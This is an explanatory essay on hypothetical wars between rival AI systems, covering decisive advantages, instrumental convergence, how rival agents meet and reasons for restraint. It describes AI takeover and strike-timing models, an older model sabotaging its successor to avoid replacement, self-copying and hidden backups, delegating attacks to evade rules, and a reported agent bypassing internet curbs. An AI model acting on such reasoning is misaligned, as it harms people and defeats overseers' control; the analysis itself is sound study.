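# War between rival AI systems, on Earth and in space

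## What a war between AI systems would be

A war between AI systems would be a conflict in which two or more of them use force, sabotage or threats against one another for control of something, such as a data centre, a national economy, the whole Earth or a region of space. Writers on the subject mostly have in mind *superintelligence*, AI that far exceeds human ability in almost every field, and they rely on argument, historical analogy and a little modelling. No such war has occurred, but rival companies and states do build competing AI systems. A system's *sponsor* is the company, state or group that builds it and on whose behalf it should act. The worry is that these systems might carry on their sponsors' rivalry, or a rivalry of their own, with little or no human direction.

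*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) divides the failures of groups of AI systems into miscoordination, in which systems that share a goal fail to cooperate; conflict, in which systems with different goals fail to cooperate; and collusion, in which systems cooperate where people want them to compete, as in a market. War is an extreme case of conflict, and it doesn't require a malfunction. Hammond and colleagues point out that two systems can each serve their sponsors faithfully and still come into conflict if the sponsors' interests diverge.

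### Party or weapon

A party to a war is whoever decides to start fighting, to go on and to stop. A missile is used in a war but is not a party to it, because it makes none of these decisions. To be a party, an AI system needs goals, an ability to plan, and some means of acting on the world.

An AI system's goals may be its own, acquired in training whether or not anyone intended them, or a sponsor may have delegated them ("protect this country's satellites"). A rival has little reason to care which, since either way the system has a stake in how a dispute ends. The system also has to plan, so that it can foresee that the rival will stand in its way, compare fighting with the alternatives, and allow for the rival's response. It could act through control over computers, money, machines or weapons.

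Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) divides advanced AI into four types, which help to separate parties to a war from weapons. An *oracle* answers questions, a *genie* carries out commands, a *sovereign* acts autonomously on open-ended tasks, and a *tool* is software that its designers did not intend to pursue goals. A sovereign can clearly be a party to a war. A genie is a borderline case. With a short, specific command it is closer to a weapon, but a command such as "keep our networks safe from theirs" might leave it months of decisions to make. Even a tool may not be just a weapon. Bostrom warns that a tool versatile enough to replace an agent would probably need powerful internal search and planning, and that agent-like behaviour could arise from these without anyone having planned it. So it seems better to classify a system by how it behaves than by what its makers call it.

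An oracle can act only through the people who follow its answers, but that may be enough to wage a war. In the comments under KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a reading-group post on Bostrom's book, Daniel Kokotajlo argued that an AI takeover might look like a world war between human factions, with the AI advising one of them or secretly manipulating events, rather than like robots fighting humans. A war between two AI systems could likewise look from outside like an ordinary war between two countries with very good advisers.

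### Conflicts that look similar

When states fight with AI weapons, the parties to the war are still states, and people still decide on war and peace. The weapons may well change what people decide. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, Bostrom (2017) mentions the concern that lethal autonomous weapons could set off arms races or make states readier to go to war. If a state attacked a rival's AI laboratory, the war would be about AI but still between human governments. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom suggests that a powerful state might try to acquire a foreign AI project by theft, bribery or conquest, and might destroy a project it could not acquire.

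A war between AI systems differs from a conflict between AI and humanity, which has people on one side. The two are easy to confuse because a system trying to take control would have to deal with both human opposition and rival systems, perhaps at the same time. The number of AI systems does not determine the number of sides. Bostrom observes that if many systems are copies or slight modifications of one template, they may all have the same flaw in their controls. Thousands of AI systems could then end up on one side, with humanity on the other.

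The rivalry that already exists is commercial. Companies sell competing AI products, and the less successful products lose customers. Bostrom describes a possible future where AI systems with different goals compete for human customers and investors by offering them favourable deals, much as corporations do. He doubts that this balance would last long without a state strong enough to regulate the systems and enforce the law. Such enforcement seems to be what separates competition from war. Firms seldom burn down each other's factories, largely because courts and police would punish them. If rival systems could gain more by disabling each other than by offering a better service, and nobody could stop them, competition could turn into war without any change in their goals.

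### A hard case: two defence systems

Suppose two hostile states each hand their missile defences to an automated system because people react too slowly. A radar fault leads one system to ready its launchers. The other detects this and does the same. Within minutes the two are exchanging fire, though nobody on either side has given an order. Is this a war between AI systems?

If both systems follow fixed rules, the answer is no. Each reaction triggers the next, and neither system is after anything that fighting could get it. Bostrom notes that even very simple algorithms can produce systemic failures when they interact in unexpected ways, and his example is the Flash Crash of 2010, when US share prices plunged and largely recovered within minutes amid heavy automated trading. The trading programs were not at war with one another, and the two defence systems are not either. They have had an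 accident with weapons. (The comparison flatters the defence systems in one respect: an exchange can halt trading, whereas no authority stands above two hostile states.)

In a different design, each system has the goal of preserving its own side's forces, can choose how to do so, and has a model of the other system's behaviour. One system calculates that it will lose its launchers if it waits, so it fires first. Firing is a decision that serves the system's goal and takes the opponent's behaviour into account. The system therefore meets all three conditions and counts as a party, even though a government gave it the goal and the exchange is also a war between two states.

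A war between rule-following systems differs from one between planning systems in whether an offer could change its course. A rule-following system keeps firing as long as its triggers keep arriving, whatever the other side proposes. A planning system could weigh a credible offer to stand down against its prospects if it kept fighting, which is why the theory of why wars start and how they end can apply to it. Both kinds of system act without orders, as a landmine does, so the absence of orders doesn't distinguish them.

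Real arrangements would often fall between these two. Hammond and colleagues report that advanced AI agents already recommend actions to commanders in battle. A commander who has ten seconds to approve a recommendation keeps the formal authority, but the machine has done most of the reasoning. Such a system can therefore be a party to the war to a greater or lesser degree.

### Decisive advantages and singletons

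Much of the argument about AI war concerns whether one system could become so strong that the others no longer matter. Bostrom calls this a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead in technology and other advantages large enough to take complete control of the world against all opposition. The lead needed depends on the opposition. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that a technology that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today.

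It is hard to tell whether a lead is decisive, even long afterwards. A commenter on KatjaGrace's post offered Cortés and Pizarro as examples of decisive leads, since each overthrew an empire of millions with a few hundred men. Others replied that European diseases had contributed greatly to the conquests and that many local rebels had joined the Spanish. Bostrom thinks the United States may have had a decisive military advantage, or been in a position to get one, during its nuclear monopoly of 1945 to 1949. A commenter disagreed, arguing that a few atomic bombs would not have crippled the Soviet Union, which had already survived losing a huge territory and most of its manufacturing in 1941 and 1942. The American case also shows that a state can hold such a lead without using it for conquest, although Bertrand Russell and others advocated launching or threatening a first strike.

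If the holder did use its lead, the result could be a *singleton*. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines this as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy, and it effectively controls the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. A superintelligent machine, a world dictatorship or a democratic world republic could be a singleton. Bostrom also allows for a moral code to be one, provided that its followers can monitor and enforce it everywhere.

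Under this broad definition, a singleton can arise without conquest. If rival AI systems set up a joint authority that none of them could later defy, that authority would be a singleton. Whether a power counts as a singleton also depends on distance. In Bostrom's view, a government of the whole Earth would not qualify if independent space colonies or alien civilisations were within its reach, but the universe could contain any number of singletons if they were too far apart to affect one another. A peace that one power has imposed on Earth could therefore end once settlers leave.

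A *unipolar outcome* is a future in which one AI system holds decisive power, and a *multipolar outcome* is one in which several do. Both terms come from international relations, where, according to the EA Forum, scholars classify arrangements as unipolar, bipolar or multipolar by the number of centres of power. Writers on AI usually count two powers as multipolar. War between AI systems requires power to be divided at the time of the fighting, but divided power doesn't have to lead to war, and Bostrom's chapter on multipolar outcomes is largely about wages, population growth and the ownership of capital. He doesn't think such a world would necessarily last. In the 2005 note he thought it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth would eventually form a singleton, partly because human societies have grown from bands to chiefdoms to nation states, a real trend but weak evidence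 for a forecast about machines.

A theory of war between AI systems also has to cover cases where one side is so much stronger that the other can hardly fight back. A suppression that lasts an afternoon matters as much for who ends up in control as a war that lasts years. Sebastian_Hagen, another commenter under KatjaGrace's post, argued that "containment" or "sabotage" would describe such a case better than "war", which is a fair point about usage.

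### Where the question comes from

An early treatment of the idea is *Colossus* (1966), a novel by the British author Dennis Feltham Jones, which Universal Pictures released as a film, *Colossus: The Forbin Project*, in 1970. In the novel, an American president gives a computer irreversible control of the nuclear arsenal because he believes an unemotional machine will keep the country safer. The computer, Colossus, soon detects a Soviet counterpart called Guardian, and both machines request a direct link. They start by exchanging mathematics and are soon exchanging scientific theories too fast for anyone to follow. Alarmed, the two governments cut the connection. Each machine then launches a nuclear missile at the other's country and refuses to intercept the incoming one until the link is restored. The governments give in, and the machines go on to take control of the world together. Hammond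 and colleagues would have to call this collusion, since two systems built to oppose each other cooperate against their sponsors. The novel describes an alternative to war that any serious treatment has to consider, though it is not evidence of how real systems would behave.

The modern argument grew out of a dispute about how quickly AI would improve. In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated the future of AI on the blog Overcoming Bias. According to LessWrong's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, they continued in person at the trading firm Jane Street Capital in June 2011, and an ebook of the debate followed in 2013. "Foom" was their word for a sudden, explosive rise in an AI's abilities. Yudkowsky held that a single AI able to improve its own design might quickly overtake the rest of the world. Hanson agreed that AI would help improve AI,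 but expected the process to be slower and to spread across many organisations. If Yudkowsky was right, the first such system would probably face no serious rival. On Hanson's view, many systems of similar strength would develop at the same time and would have to find a way to coexist.

Bostrom argues in his book that, as a rough rule, two projects are very unlikely to go from human-level ability to superintelligence at the same time if the rise takes hours, days or weeks. If it takes years or decades, several projects will probably go through it at once. For speeds in between, he thinks either outcome is possible.

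### Three questions

For two rival systems to meet, a second capable system would have to exist within reach of the first before the first could prevent it. Whether this happens depends partly on how far apart the leading developers are in their progress.

AI systems with opposed goals would not necessarily want to fight, since war destroys computers, factories and energy that they could have divided between them. Even a system that cares only about its own goal has a reason to prefer a settlement with small losses to a victory with large ones.

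The stronger AI system would not necessarily win a war. *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition*, a student dissertation (Wu, 2022), argues that rivals need only the capacity to resist the leader, not to conquer it, and that they can usually acquire this sooner. This is plausible for states with armies and borders, but less clearly so for software that an attacker might disable in seconds. A war could also break out when neither side is able to win, because one misjudged its chances. A system that expects to be able to win this year but not next year has a reason to attack now, even if it would otherwise have been content to share.

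## How rival AI systems would meet

How well a system can judge its chances against a rival depends partly on how the two meet. On Earth they might deal with each other over the internet, face each other on behalf of hostile sponsors, or run side by side inside the company that built both. In space they might meet as two industries competing for the same asteroids, or as civilisations expanding from different stars. The table compares these routes. Its entries are rough judgements based on physics and how computers work today, because no superintelligences have met yet.

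| Route | What a system can learn about the other | One-way message | Can it copy itself out of reach? | Can either side strike unnoticed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Networks and markets | Its behaviour and often its underlying model, but not its reasoning | Under a second | Yes, if it can obtain its own files and find computers to run them | Yes, by breaking into the other's computers |
| Hostile sponsors | Whatever spies, satellites and its own sponsor report | Hours or days through officials, under a second by direct link | Only with its sponsor's help or by escaping | Yes by cyberattack; a long-range missile gives up to half an hour's warning |
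| One developer | Possibly everything, including its internal parameters | Under a second | Only by getting past the developer's security | Yes, by tampering with training or shared machines |
| Solar system | Movements, construction and heat, but little about software | About 1 second to the Moon, 3 to 22 minutes to Mars, 4 hours to Neptune | Yes, by ship, or by radio to a waiting computer | Yes with beams; large ships would be visible for weeks or months |
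| Between stars | How it looked years or millennia ago | 4 years to the nearest star, up to about 100,000 across the galaxy | Yes, if it leaves early and fast enough | Almost, with objects close to the speed of light |

### Over shared networks and markets

Companies now sell AI *agents*, programs that use a language model to carry out a task in several steps, such as finding and booking a hotel. A customer's agent may have to deal with a business's agent that runs on a rival AI company's model, so the two need a common way to communicate. One widely supported standard is the Agent2Agent protocol, or A2A. Google announced it in April 2025 and soon handed it to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts shared software projects.

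*Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)* (Rijo, 2026) describes how an exchange between agents works. An agent publishes an "Agent Card", a file that lists what it can do and how to reach it. A second agent reads the card, proves its identity and sends a request. It then receives either an immediate answer or a task that it can follow to completion, which may pause if the work needs more information or an approval. The second agent sees only what comes back, not the first agent's reasoning, memory or tools.

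AI agents can hand tasks to each other through the A2A protocol without a person arranging it, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026). The same announcement said the foundation would host the protocol from August 2026. Huawei uses A2A between its phone assistant and the agents inside apps, and Tencent's WeChat is connecting to the assistants of Huawei and other phone makers. The protocol's supporters include direct competitors, and the news site AlgeriaTech lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the foundation's backers.

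It is harder to say how much agents use these channels. The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) reports that support grew from over 50 organisations to over 150 in a year, but an organisation can support a standard without using it much. Yan, Huang and Duan (2026), in *CAPTA*, cite the security company DataDome, which counted more than 6.6 billion requests from AI agents in one month of the second quarter of 2026. Most of those presumably went to ordinary websites rather than to other agents.

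In June 2026 the cryptocurrency exchange OKX launched a marketplace where AI agents hire each other and settle the payments themselves (PYMNTS, *OKX Launches Marketplace for AI Agents to Do Business*, 2026). On 6 October (Neely, *Sierra Personal Agent Protocol*, 2026), the software company Sierra announced a standard that it is developing with Meta and partners such as Walmart. The standard would let a business send a customer's agent to the business's website or to its own agent, which might handle a warranty claim (The Paypers, *Meta and Sierra develop AI agent protocol*). Many such standards already exist, and PYMNTS expects that no single one will win (*The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards*, 2026).

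Haggling is harder than placing an order because each side has a limit that it wants to keep secret. *How AI Agents Can Negotiate and Transact on the Open Agentic Web* (2026), from the IT services company Cognizant, describes a demonstration in which a customer's agent negotiates with a hotel's. Cognizant worries that a language model might reveal its side's limit or exceed it, so a separate program with fixed rules compares the two sides' terms and decides whether a deal is possible. This is a vendor's demonstration, but it suggests that at least one builder of such systems doesn't yet trust agents to bargain alone.

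Agents from different makers also meet on Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents that opened in January 2026. Its agents run on models such as Claude, GPT and Gemini, according to *Do Recommendation Algorithms Work When Users Are LLM Agents?* (2026). The mix may be lopsided. *Lexical Persistence Without Semantic Entrenchment in AI Agent Communities* (2026) used keywords to sort 10,465 agents that had introduced themselves on the site. It counted 1,014 as Claude, 82 as Gemini and 35 as GPT, but could not identify the model family of nearly two thirds.

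*Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) covers 19.6 million comments from about 185,000 active agents on Moltbook up to 6 October. Weekly active agents peaked near 124,000 around the launch, then fell to less than a tenth of that. The paper also cites an investigation by the security firm Wiz, which found about 17,000 people behind 1.5 million registered accounts. Even in discussions with 25 or more comments, the longest chain of replies was typically only three comments deep. Agents from different makers are certainly in contact, but mostly for errands and chat, and we can learn little from this about how systems with opposed goals would deal with each other.

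Agents can reveal more about themselves than the protocols require. Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) found in *Known By Their Actions* that a classifier on a website could often identify which of 14 models was running a visiting agent. It scored up to 96% on a measure that counts both missed and false identifications, but accuracy fell to near chance when the same models ran in agent software that was new to the classifier. Yan and colleagues report 99% average accuracy across 25 models in their own tests. An attacker that knows its opponent's model can choose a method to suit that model's weaknesses. In the simulated markets of *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), for example, some models were more susceptible to manipulation than others. But the model's name doesn't reveal the agent's instructions, which may matter more for whether the agent will attack.

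Most commercial agents send their requests to a model on its maker's servers and don't hold the model's files, so they can't simply copy themselves across the internet. To get out of reach, a system would need those files and enough specialised chips to run them. Breaking into a rival's computers may be easier to hide. When the SolarWinds attack was discovered in December 2020, the intruders had been inside US government networks for months.

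Some contact between AI systems is unauthorized. In September 2026, an OpenAI agent in training contacted an outside chatbot without permission, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*.

### Through hostile sponsors

The defence systems of two hostile states might never exchange a message before they fight. Each would know the other mainly from satellite images, intercepted signals and intelligence reports, and its sponsor would decide what to pass on. A sponsor might exaggerate the threat, by mistake or deliberately, and the system might have no way to check. Colossus and Guardian start out with no direct link in Jones's novel. Without one, any offer has to go through officials, who may need days to answer it, while the fighting could be over in minutes.

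Secrecy also affects whether a system can survive an attack. A state that guards its system's files against foreign spies makes it harder for the system to copy itself elsewhere, but the state might put backups in bunkers or submarines for its own reasons.

Warning time depends on the weapon. An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to arrive, and satellites can detect the launch almost at once. A cyberattack may stay hidden until it has done its damage, so a state may have to treat any unexplained fault as a possible attack.

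### Inside one developer

A developer's own systems can also become rivals. Hammond and colleagues note that software is easy to duplicate, so a company can spread the cost of training one model over millions of copies. The copies start out identical but may diverge as they accumulate memories, receive different instructions or are trained further. It is unclear whether such differences would ever amount to opposed goals. Successive versions of a model differ more than copies do, and an older version might have a reason to resist its replacement.

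Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) is a small example of one company's models dealing with each other. For a week, Claude agents bought and sold the belongings of 69 Anthropic employees without asking for their approval, closing 186 real deals. In parallel test markets, Anthropic gave some employees Claude Opus 4.5, its strongest model at the time, and others the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more on average as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, in markets where the median price was $12. Yet participants rated the two models' deals almost equally fair. The experiment shows that people with the weaker agent may not notice their disadvantage, but it can't show how agents from rival makers would treat each other, since every agent was a Claude model.

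Systems inside one company could in principle know each other far better than any human rivals have. A system with access to the company's files could inspect another's parameters, or run a copy of it to see how it responds to an offer or a threat. The same access would make an attack easy to hide, especially if one version helps to train or test the next. But the developer can shut either system down or restore an earlier version if it notices the attack in time.

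### In the solar system

Two industries run by AI might compete for the metal in the same asteroids, or the same orbits for a Dyson swarm, a large number of solar collectors around the Sun. Both would have come from Earth, so they would probably have records of each other from before they left. These records might be badly out of date if both had redesigned themselves since.

Large movements would be hard to hide, because engines and factories give off heat that stands out against cold space. Intentions would be easier to hide. A telescope might show that a rival is building thousands of mirrors, but not whether it plans to collect sunlight with them or use them as a weapon. An offer and its reply could take 45 minutes between Earth and Mars. That delay wouldn't prevent a treaty, but the two sides couldn't watch each other in real time.

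A system could send a copy of itself by radio to any suitable computer, or put one on a ship. A dormant copy inside one of the more than a million known asteroids would give off little heat and could be very hard to find. A large ship would probably be visible for most of its journey. A laser beam gives no warning, because it arrives at the same time as the light that would reveal it.

### Between stars

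If two systems expand from different stars, each sees the other only as it was when the light left. At ten light years, each sees its rival as it was ten years ago and waits twenty years for a reply to any message. The same delay makes targeting harder.

The delay also determines how much warning there is. If an object leaves a star at distance *D* and travels at speed *v*, the light from its departure arrives after *D/c*, where *c* is the speed of light, and the object arrives after *D/v*, so the warning time is *D/v − D/c*. From ten light years away, an object travelling at half the speed of light gives ten years' warning, and one at 99% of the speed of light gives about five weeks. The same formula holds for weapons and settlers, so a civilisation that expanded at nearly the speed of light would become visible only shortly before it arrived.

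Systems that left Earth centuries apart would share a history, but an alien system might have nothing in common with ours except physics and mathematics. The two would probably also differ greatly in age, because the universe is almost 14 billion years old and it would be a remarkable coincidence if two civilisations had built their first advanced AI within even a thousand years of each other. With a head start of millions of years, the older system would probably hold more territory, but it might not have better weapons, because technology may have limits that both sides have already reached.

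### Why the manner of meeting matters

Systems that develop side by side on Earth may have years in which neither can destroy the other. They can watch each other, learn which promises the other keeps, and agree on how to divide things before either is strong enough to take everything. They could also set up inspections while these still require few resources.

Early contact between rival systems might not help much, for two reasons. A weak system under observation has good reason to behave well whatever its goals are, so years of honest dealing may be poor evidence of what it would do once it was strong. Contact also creates danger, because a network connection that lets one system inspect another may also let it break in, and a system that sees a rival pulling ahead may attack early. Early contact still seems likely to help on balance, but only if it includes ways of checking more than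 outward behaviour.

Rivals that meet late may differ greatly in strength. If both know which is stronger, the weaker may give way without a fight. War is more likely when they disagree about which is stronger, and rivals in different star systems would have to judge each other's strength from information that is years or millennia old. But distance also offers some protection, because an attacker would struggle to reach everything its rival owns before the rival could respond.

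By this reasoning, the worst way for rival systems to meet may be through hostile sponsors on Earth, because secrecy leaves each system poorly informed about the other and an attack can still arrive in seconds. Meeting through commerce gives more opportunity to learn about the other system, but developers would have to use that opportunity. Hammond and colleagues observed in 2025 that developers build and test their systems in isolation, even though the systems will soon interact.

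## Whether an AI would want to eliminate its rivals

Secrecy and fast weapons make a war easier to start, but a system also needs a motive. The usual argument is that almost any goal, even one that looks harmless, would give a powerful system a reason to remove other powerful systems. This argument doesn't depend on the system hating its rivals or wanting power for its own sake.

### The argument

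Most of the argument comes from the AI researcher Steve Omohundro and from Bostrom. Omohundro (2008) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that any sufficiently advanced system will have certain tendencies unless its designers explicitly counteract them. His favourite example is a chess robot whose only goal is to win games. It can't win if it is unplugged, so it has a reason to stop people from unplugging it. More computers and money would help it play better, so it also has a reason to acquire them. Omohundro (2013) adds in *Rational agents have universal drives* that when others hold resources, a system will have reasons to take them "by trade, manipulation, theft, domination, or murder". A system that reaches a resource first can also keep others from using it.

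Bostrom (2012) argues in *The Superintelligent Will* that some intermediate aims, such as staying in existence and gathering resources, help with so many final goals that many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. He calls this *instrumental convergence*. Even a system that only wanted to calculate the digits of pi would often have a reason to acquire unlimited resources and, if possible, to eliminate threats to itself and its goals. Bostrom mentions human beings as possible threats in a footnote, but a second superintelligence would be a more serious one.

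Applied to rivals, the argument has four premises:

1. The system has goals that more control would serve.
2. A rival of similar power can obstruct those goals.
3. The rival may grow stronger.
4. By the system's own goals, removing the rival is better than living with it.

The conclusion is that the system will remove the rival if it can.

A little algebra shows how much depends on the last premise. Let *W* be the value, by the system's own goals, of attacking and winning, *L* the value of attacking and losing, and *C* the value of leaving the rival alone. If the chance of winning is *p*, an attack is worth *pW* + (1 − *p*)*L*. This is more than *C* when

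*p* > (*C* − *L*) / (*W* − *L*).

If living with the rival is almost as good as victory, only a near-certain win justifies an attack, but any chance of winning justifies one if living with the rival is as bad as defeat. The disagreement about motives is mostly about *C*, the value of living with the rival. The chance of winning, *p*, is a separate question.

### Fight now or lose later

One version of the argument, which turns up on internet forums, is that a system which lets others arise will have to fight for its life repeatedly until it loses, so only a singleton would be safe. For example, with a 1% risk of defeat each year, a system has about a 37% chance of lasting a century and less than a 1% chance of lasting five centuries.

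But the yearly risk of defeat need not stay the same. If it starts at 1% and halves every year, the chance of ever being defeated is only about 2%. Treaties or better defences might reduce the risk, although new weapons and new rivals could raise it again. The forum claim also assumes that a system would fight to fulfil its goals completely, but a system content with half the galaxy has no need to fight for the rest.

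An essay posted online applies the argument to successive versions of one product and predicts a battle royale among AI systems. A software update may change what a system is trying to achieve. In the essay's example, training rewards the older version of a paperclip-making AI, alpha, for blue paperclips and the newer version, beta, for red ones. If beta takes over the world, all the paperclips will be red, which is worthless by alpha's goals. Beta also has fewer bugs and more training data, so alpha will probably lose if it waits. Its best chance is to sabotage beta or seize control before beta is ready. Beta will later face the same problem with its own successor.

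For alpha, *C* and *L* are both zero, so it should attack however poor its chances. The essay also models when a system should strike. Suppose a system's chance of defeating humanity starts at *p*₀ and grows by a factor *a* each year, the number of competing systems grows by a factor *b*, and each system is equally likely to win the war among them after humanity's defeat. The system's overall chance after *t* years is then *p*₀(*a*/*b*)ᵗ, until its chance against humanity reaches 100%. If *a* is larger than *b*, it should wait until that point and then strike. If it improves so slowly that *a* is smaller than *b*, its overall chance only falls, so it should attack at once, whether *p*₀ is 10% or 0.001%.

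The model leaves out what a system could get by not attacking. That makes sense for alpha only because, in the example, neither version values the other's color of paperclip at all. If alpha valued a red paperclip at 90% of a blue one, letting beta take over would give it 90% of the best possible outcome. If a war would destroy a tenth of the world's resources, even certain victory would leave alpha with the same 90%, so it would have nothing to gain by fighting. An update that only fixed bugs would serve alpha's goals. Bostrom points out that software can easily switch bodies or make exact duplicates, so the survival of its goals may matter to it much more than the survival of a particular copy.

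A small change in how a goal is defined can greatly change the outcome when a powerful system pursues that goal to the limit. Suppose an AI, alpha, wants paperclips that hold paper, but the definition given to its successor, beta, leaves out the paper. Beta might fill the world with microscopic loops of wire that alpha considers worthless. Whether the two become enemies therefore depends on how much the outcomes would differ rather than how much the code does, and neither alpha nor the developer may be able to tell in advance. Successive versions could become mortal enemies, but a slight difference in goals isn't enough by itself to cause this.

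### Whether more control is worth pursuing

An agent that would benefit from power won't necessarily do whatever it takes to get it. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad uses himself as an example. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) makes the related objection that convergence arguments tend to start from an agent with one overriding goal, whereas truly intelligent agents would have to balance many values.

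This objection may hold better for attacks on humans than for attacks on rival AI systems. A system trained on human values might refuse to hurt people and still see nothing wrong with deleting a competitor's software, particularly if it thought the competitor was dangerous. Caring about people could itself be a reason to attack a ruthless rival.

Researchers have also tried to prove that agents seek power. Thorstad discusses a theorem that Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021. In their model, an agent moves between a finite number of states, each with a reward. For example, it might be able to enter a room with several possible moves, enter a room with fewer, or shut down and stay in one state forever. If we shuffle the rewards among the states in every possible way, the room with more moves tends to be the best choice and shutdown the worst. Turner and colleagues conjectured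 from this that agents that care about the distant future will tend to accumulate resources at the expense of any other agents around them.

The theorem doesn't establish that. Thorstad objects that an agent acts on the rewards it actually has, not on a shuffled version of them. He also cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who argues that eliminating other agents can reduce an agent's options, because it leaves fewer agents to interact with. *The Veto Variable* (2026) reports Gallow's finding that randomly chosen desires bias agents towards certain choices but don't guarantee them. Even a slight bias could matter if there were thousands of systems, since a few might act on it.

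Omohundro's argument also requires AI systems to be fairly consistent in pursuing their goals. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, gives the example of someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis, and so wastes time and energy driving in circles. He argues that a self-improving system would want to remove such flaws and would end up acting like the rational agent of economics, which maximises expected value. *AI prediction case study 5* objects that this doesn't follow, because calculating the expected value of every action takes too much computation and real agents can only be approximately rational. That is right, but an approximately rational system could still work out that a rival is in its way, as human governments do.

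The objection from bounded goals is more damaging. A system that only has to keep one factory running has no use for a galaxy, so *C* is almost as high as *W*. Bostrom answers that even a system whose goal is to make 32 paperclips could never be completely sure that it had succeeded. If acquiring extra resources had no downside, it might keep acquiring them to recount and retest the paperclips. Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, thinks designers could probably prevent this quite easily by rounding off the system's estimate of its chance of success or attaching a small penalty to each further action.

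Such fixes would stop a system from chasing tiny gains in certainty, but they wouldn't make it ignore a serious threat. If a rival has a 5% chance of seizing the factory, the danger is too large to round down to zero, and a rival with unlimited ambitions will want the factory along with everything else. Bounded goals would do far more for peace if both systems had them and each knew the other did.

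### Obstacle or trading partner

Bostrom is cautious about applying his argument to an AI with rivals. His example of unlimited expansion into space assumes a singleton, an agent with no powerful rivals. If a superintelligence may have such rivals, he writes, strategic considerations complicate its reasons in ways we don't fully understand, and may significantly change the conclusion.

An AI may have less reason to eliminate a rival that is useful to it. In *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, Shulman (2010) argues that aggression depends on what an AI expects from conflict compared with what it expects from cooperation. He was writing about conflict with humanity, but the comparison applies equally to another AI. A lower chance of victory therefore makes an AI less likely to want a fight.

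Trade makes cooperation more attractive. Suppose two systems can each produce 100 units alone, or 120 each if they specialise and trade. A war would leave the winner with everything, but would destroy a fifth of their combined capacity of 200, leaving 160. A system would gain on average by attacking if its chance of victory was above 62.5% without trade, or above 75% with it. Even with trade, a system that was 90% sure of winning would expect to gain by attacking.

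The gains from trade might also shrink over time. People trade partly because nobody can be a surgeon, a farmer and an engineer at once. An AI that captured its rival's computers could run copies of itself on them and train each copy for a different job. It would still lose any knowledge that only the rival had, and the war might destroy many of the computers it wanted. So trade probably does most to discourage war early on, while the systems have different skills and depend on equipment that is hard to replace. Even a system that valued having many different minds might not spare a powerful rival, because it could replace the rival with many weaker minds.

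Eckersley suggests, in two unproved conjectures, that whether an AI would try to disable or disempower other agents depends on how certain it is about its goals. The first is that powerful agents with precise, open-ended goals, which always leave them wanting more, will try to do so in nearly all cases. The second is that agents uncertain about their goals will try only if the others probably threaten a wide range of objectives. The second makes some sense, because an agent that isn't sure what is best has a reason to let others try something different. But a powerful rival with open-ended goals would threaten a wide range of objectives, so even an uncertain system might want to disable it.

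### Reasons to hold back

A system might also prefer a guaranteed share to a gamble on getting everything. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes training AI systems to value each additional unit of resources less than the last. The aim is to make misaligned systems willing to accept small payments instead of rebelling against humans, but the same preference would also affect how they treated each other.

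One way to describe such a preference is the formula *u*(*x*) = −*e*^(−*αx*), where *x* is an amount of money and *α* sets the degree of caution. Suppose *α* is 0.01 per dollar and two systems are competing for $100. One of them has a 60% chance of winning it all in a fight, or can have $50 without fighting. If it cares only about the average result, it values the fight at $60 and attacks, but if it follows the formula, it values the fight at about $48 and takes the $50. If the prize is a million dollars, a system that follows the formula values the same 60% chance at only about $92, so it would accept a tiny share of the prize instead of fighting.

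There is some evidence that developers could train systems to be cautious in this way. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) gave one copy of a language model a written description of a risk-averse character and trained a second copy to respond as the first did. Of the four models they tried, the two Gemma models learned to match the copy that had the description, while the two Qwen models improved much less. On differently structured questions, though, the best Qwen versions chose the appropriately cautious option 90% and 95% of the time on average, against 46% to 57% for versions trained on worked examples or preferred answers. The larger Gemma model became too cautious on questions that tested for exactly the right degree of risk aversion. The questions were all choices between hypothetical gambles, so the results are little guide to how a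 system would treat a real rival.

Risk aversion favours peace only when peace is the safer choice. If the rival might attack next year, living with it is also risky, and a very cautious system might strike first to end the uncertainty. Another limit, which Forethought acknowledges, is that small payments won't satisfy an AI that is almost certain to succeed if it rebels. Presumably they wouldn't satisfy an AI that is almost certain to defeat its rival either.

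The sponsor might have built in a rule against attacking other systems. Omohundro doubts that such a rule would hold, because an intelligent system treats a barrier as a problem to solve. If its designers made it averse to changing its own code, he suggests, it might build another program to run the changed version. A system forbidden to attack could similarly get another program to attack for it. But Omohundro also argues that systems will protect their goals from change. If living peacefully with others is one of a system's goals, rather than a rule that restricts how it pursues them, the system has a reason to preserve it. Not every sponsor would want such a limit, since a state might build a system specifically to disable an enemy's.

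An attack would also show everyone else how the attacker treats its rivals. The attacker's sponsor might shut it down, and other AI systems might join forces against it for fear of being next. A third system could stay out of the war and profit from the damage, or win people's trust by reporting the attacker. The intended victim might also deter an attack by adding a desire for retribution to its own goals and letting others see it, an idea Omohundro credits to Shulman in his talk. But fear of punishment works only while someone can identify and punish the attacker. It might lead a hostile system to choose quiet sabotage, or to wait, without making it any less hostile.

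### What the argument needs

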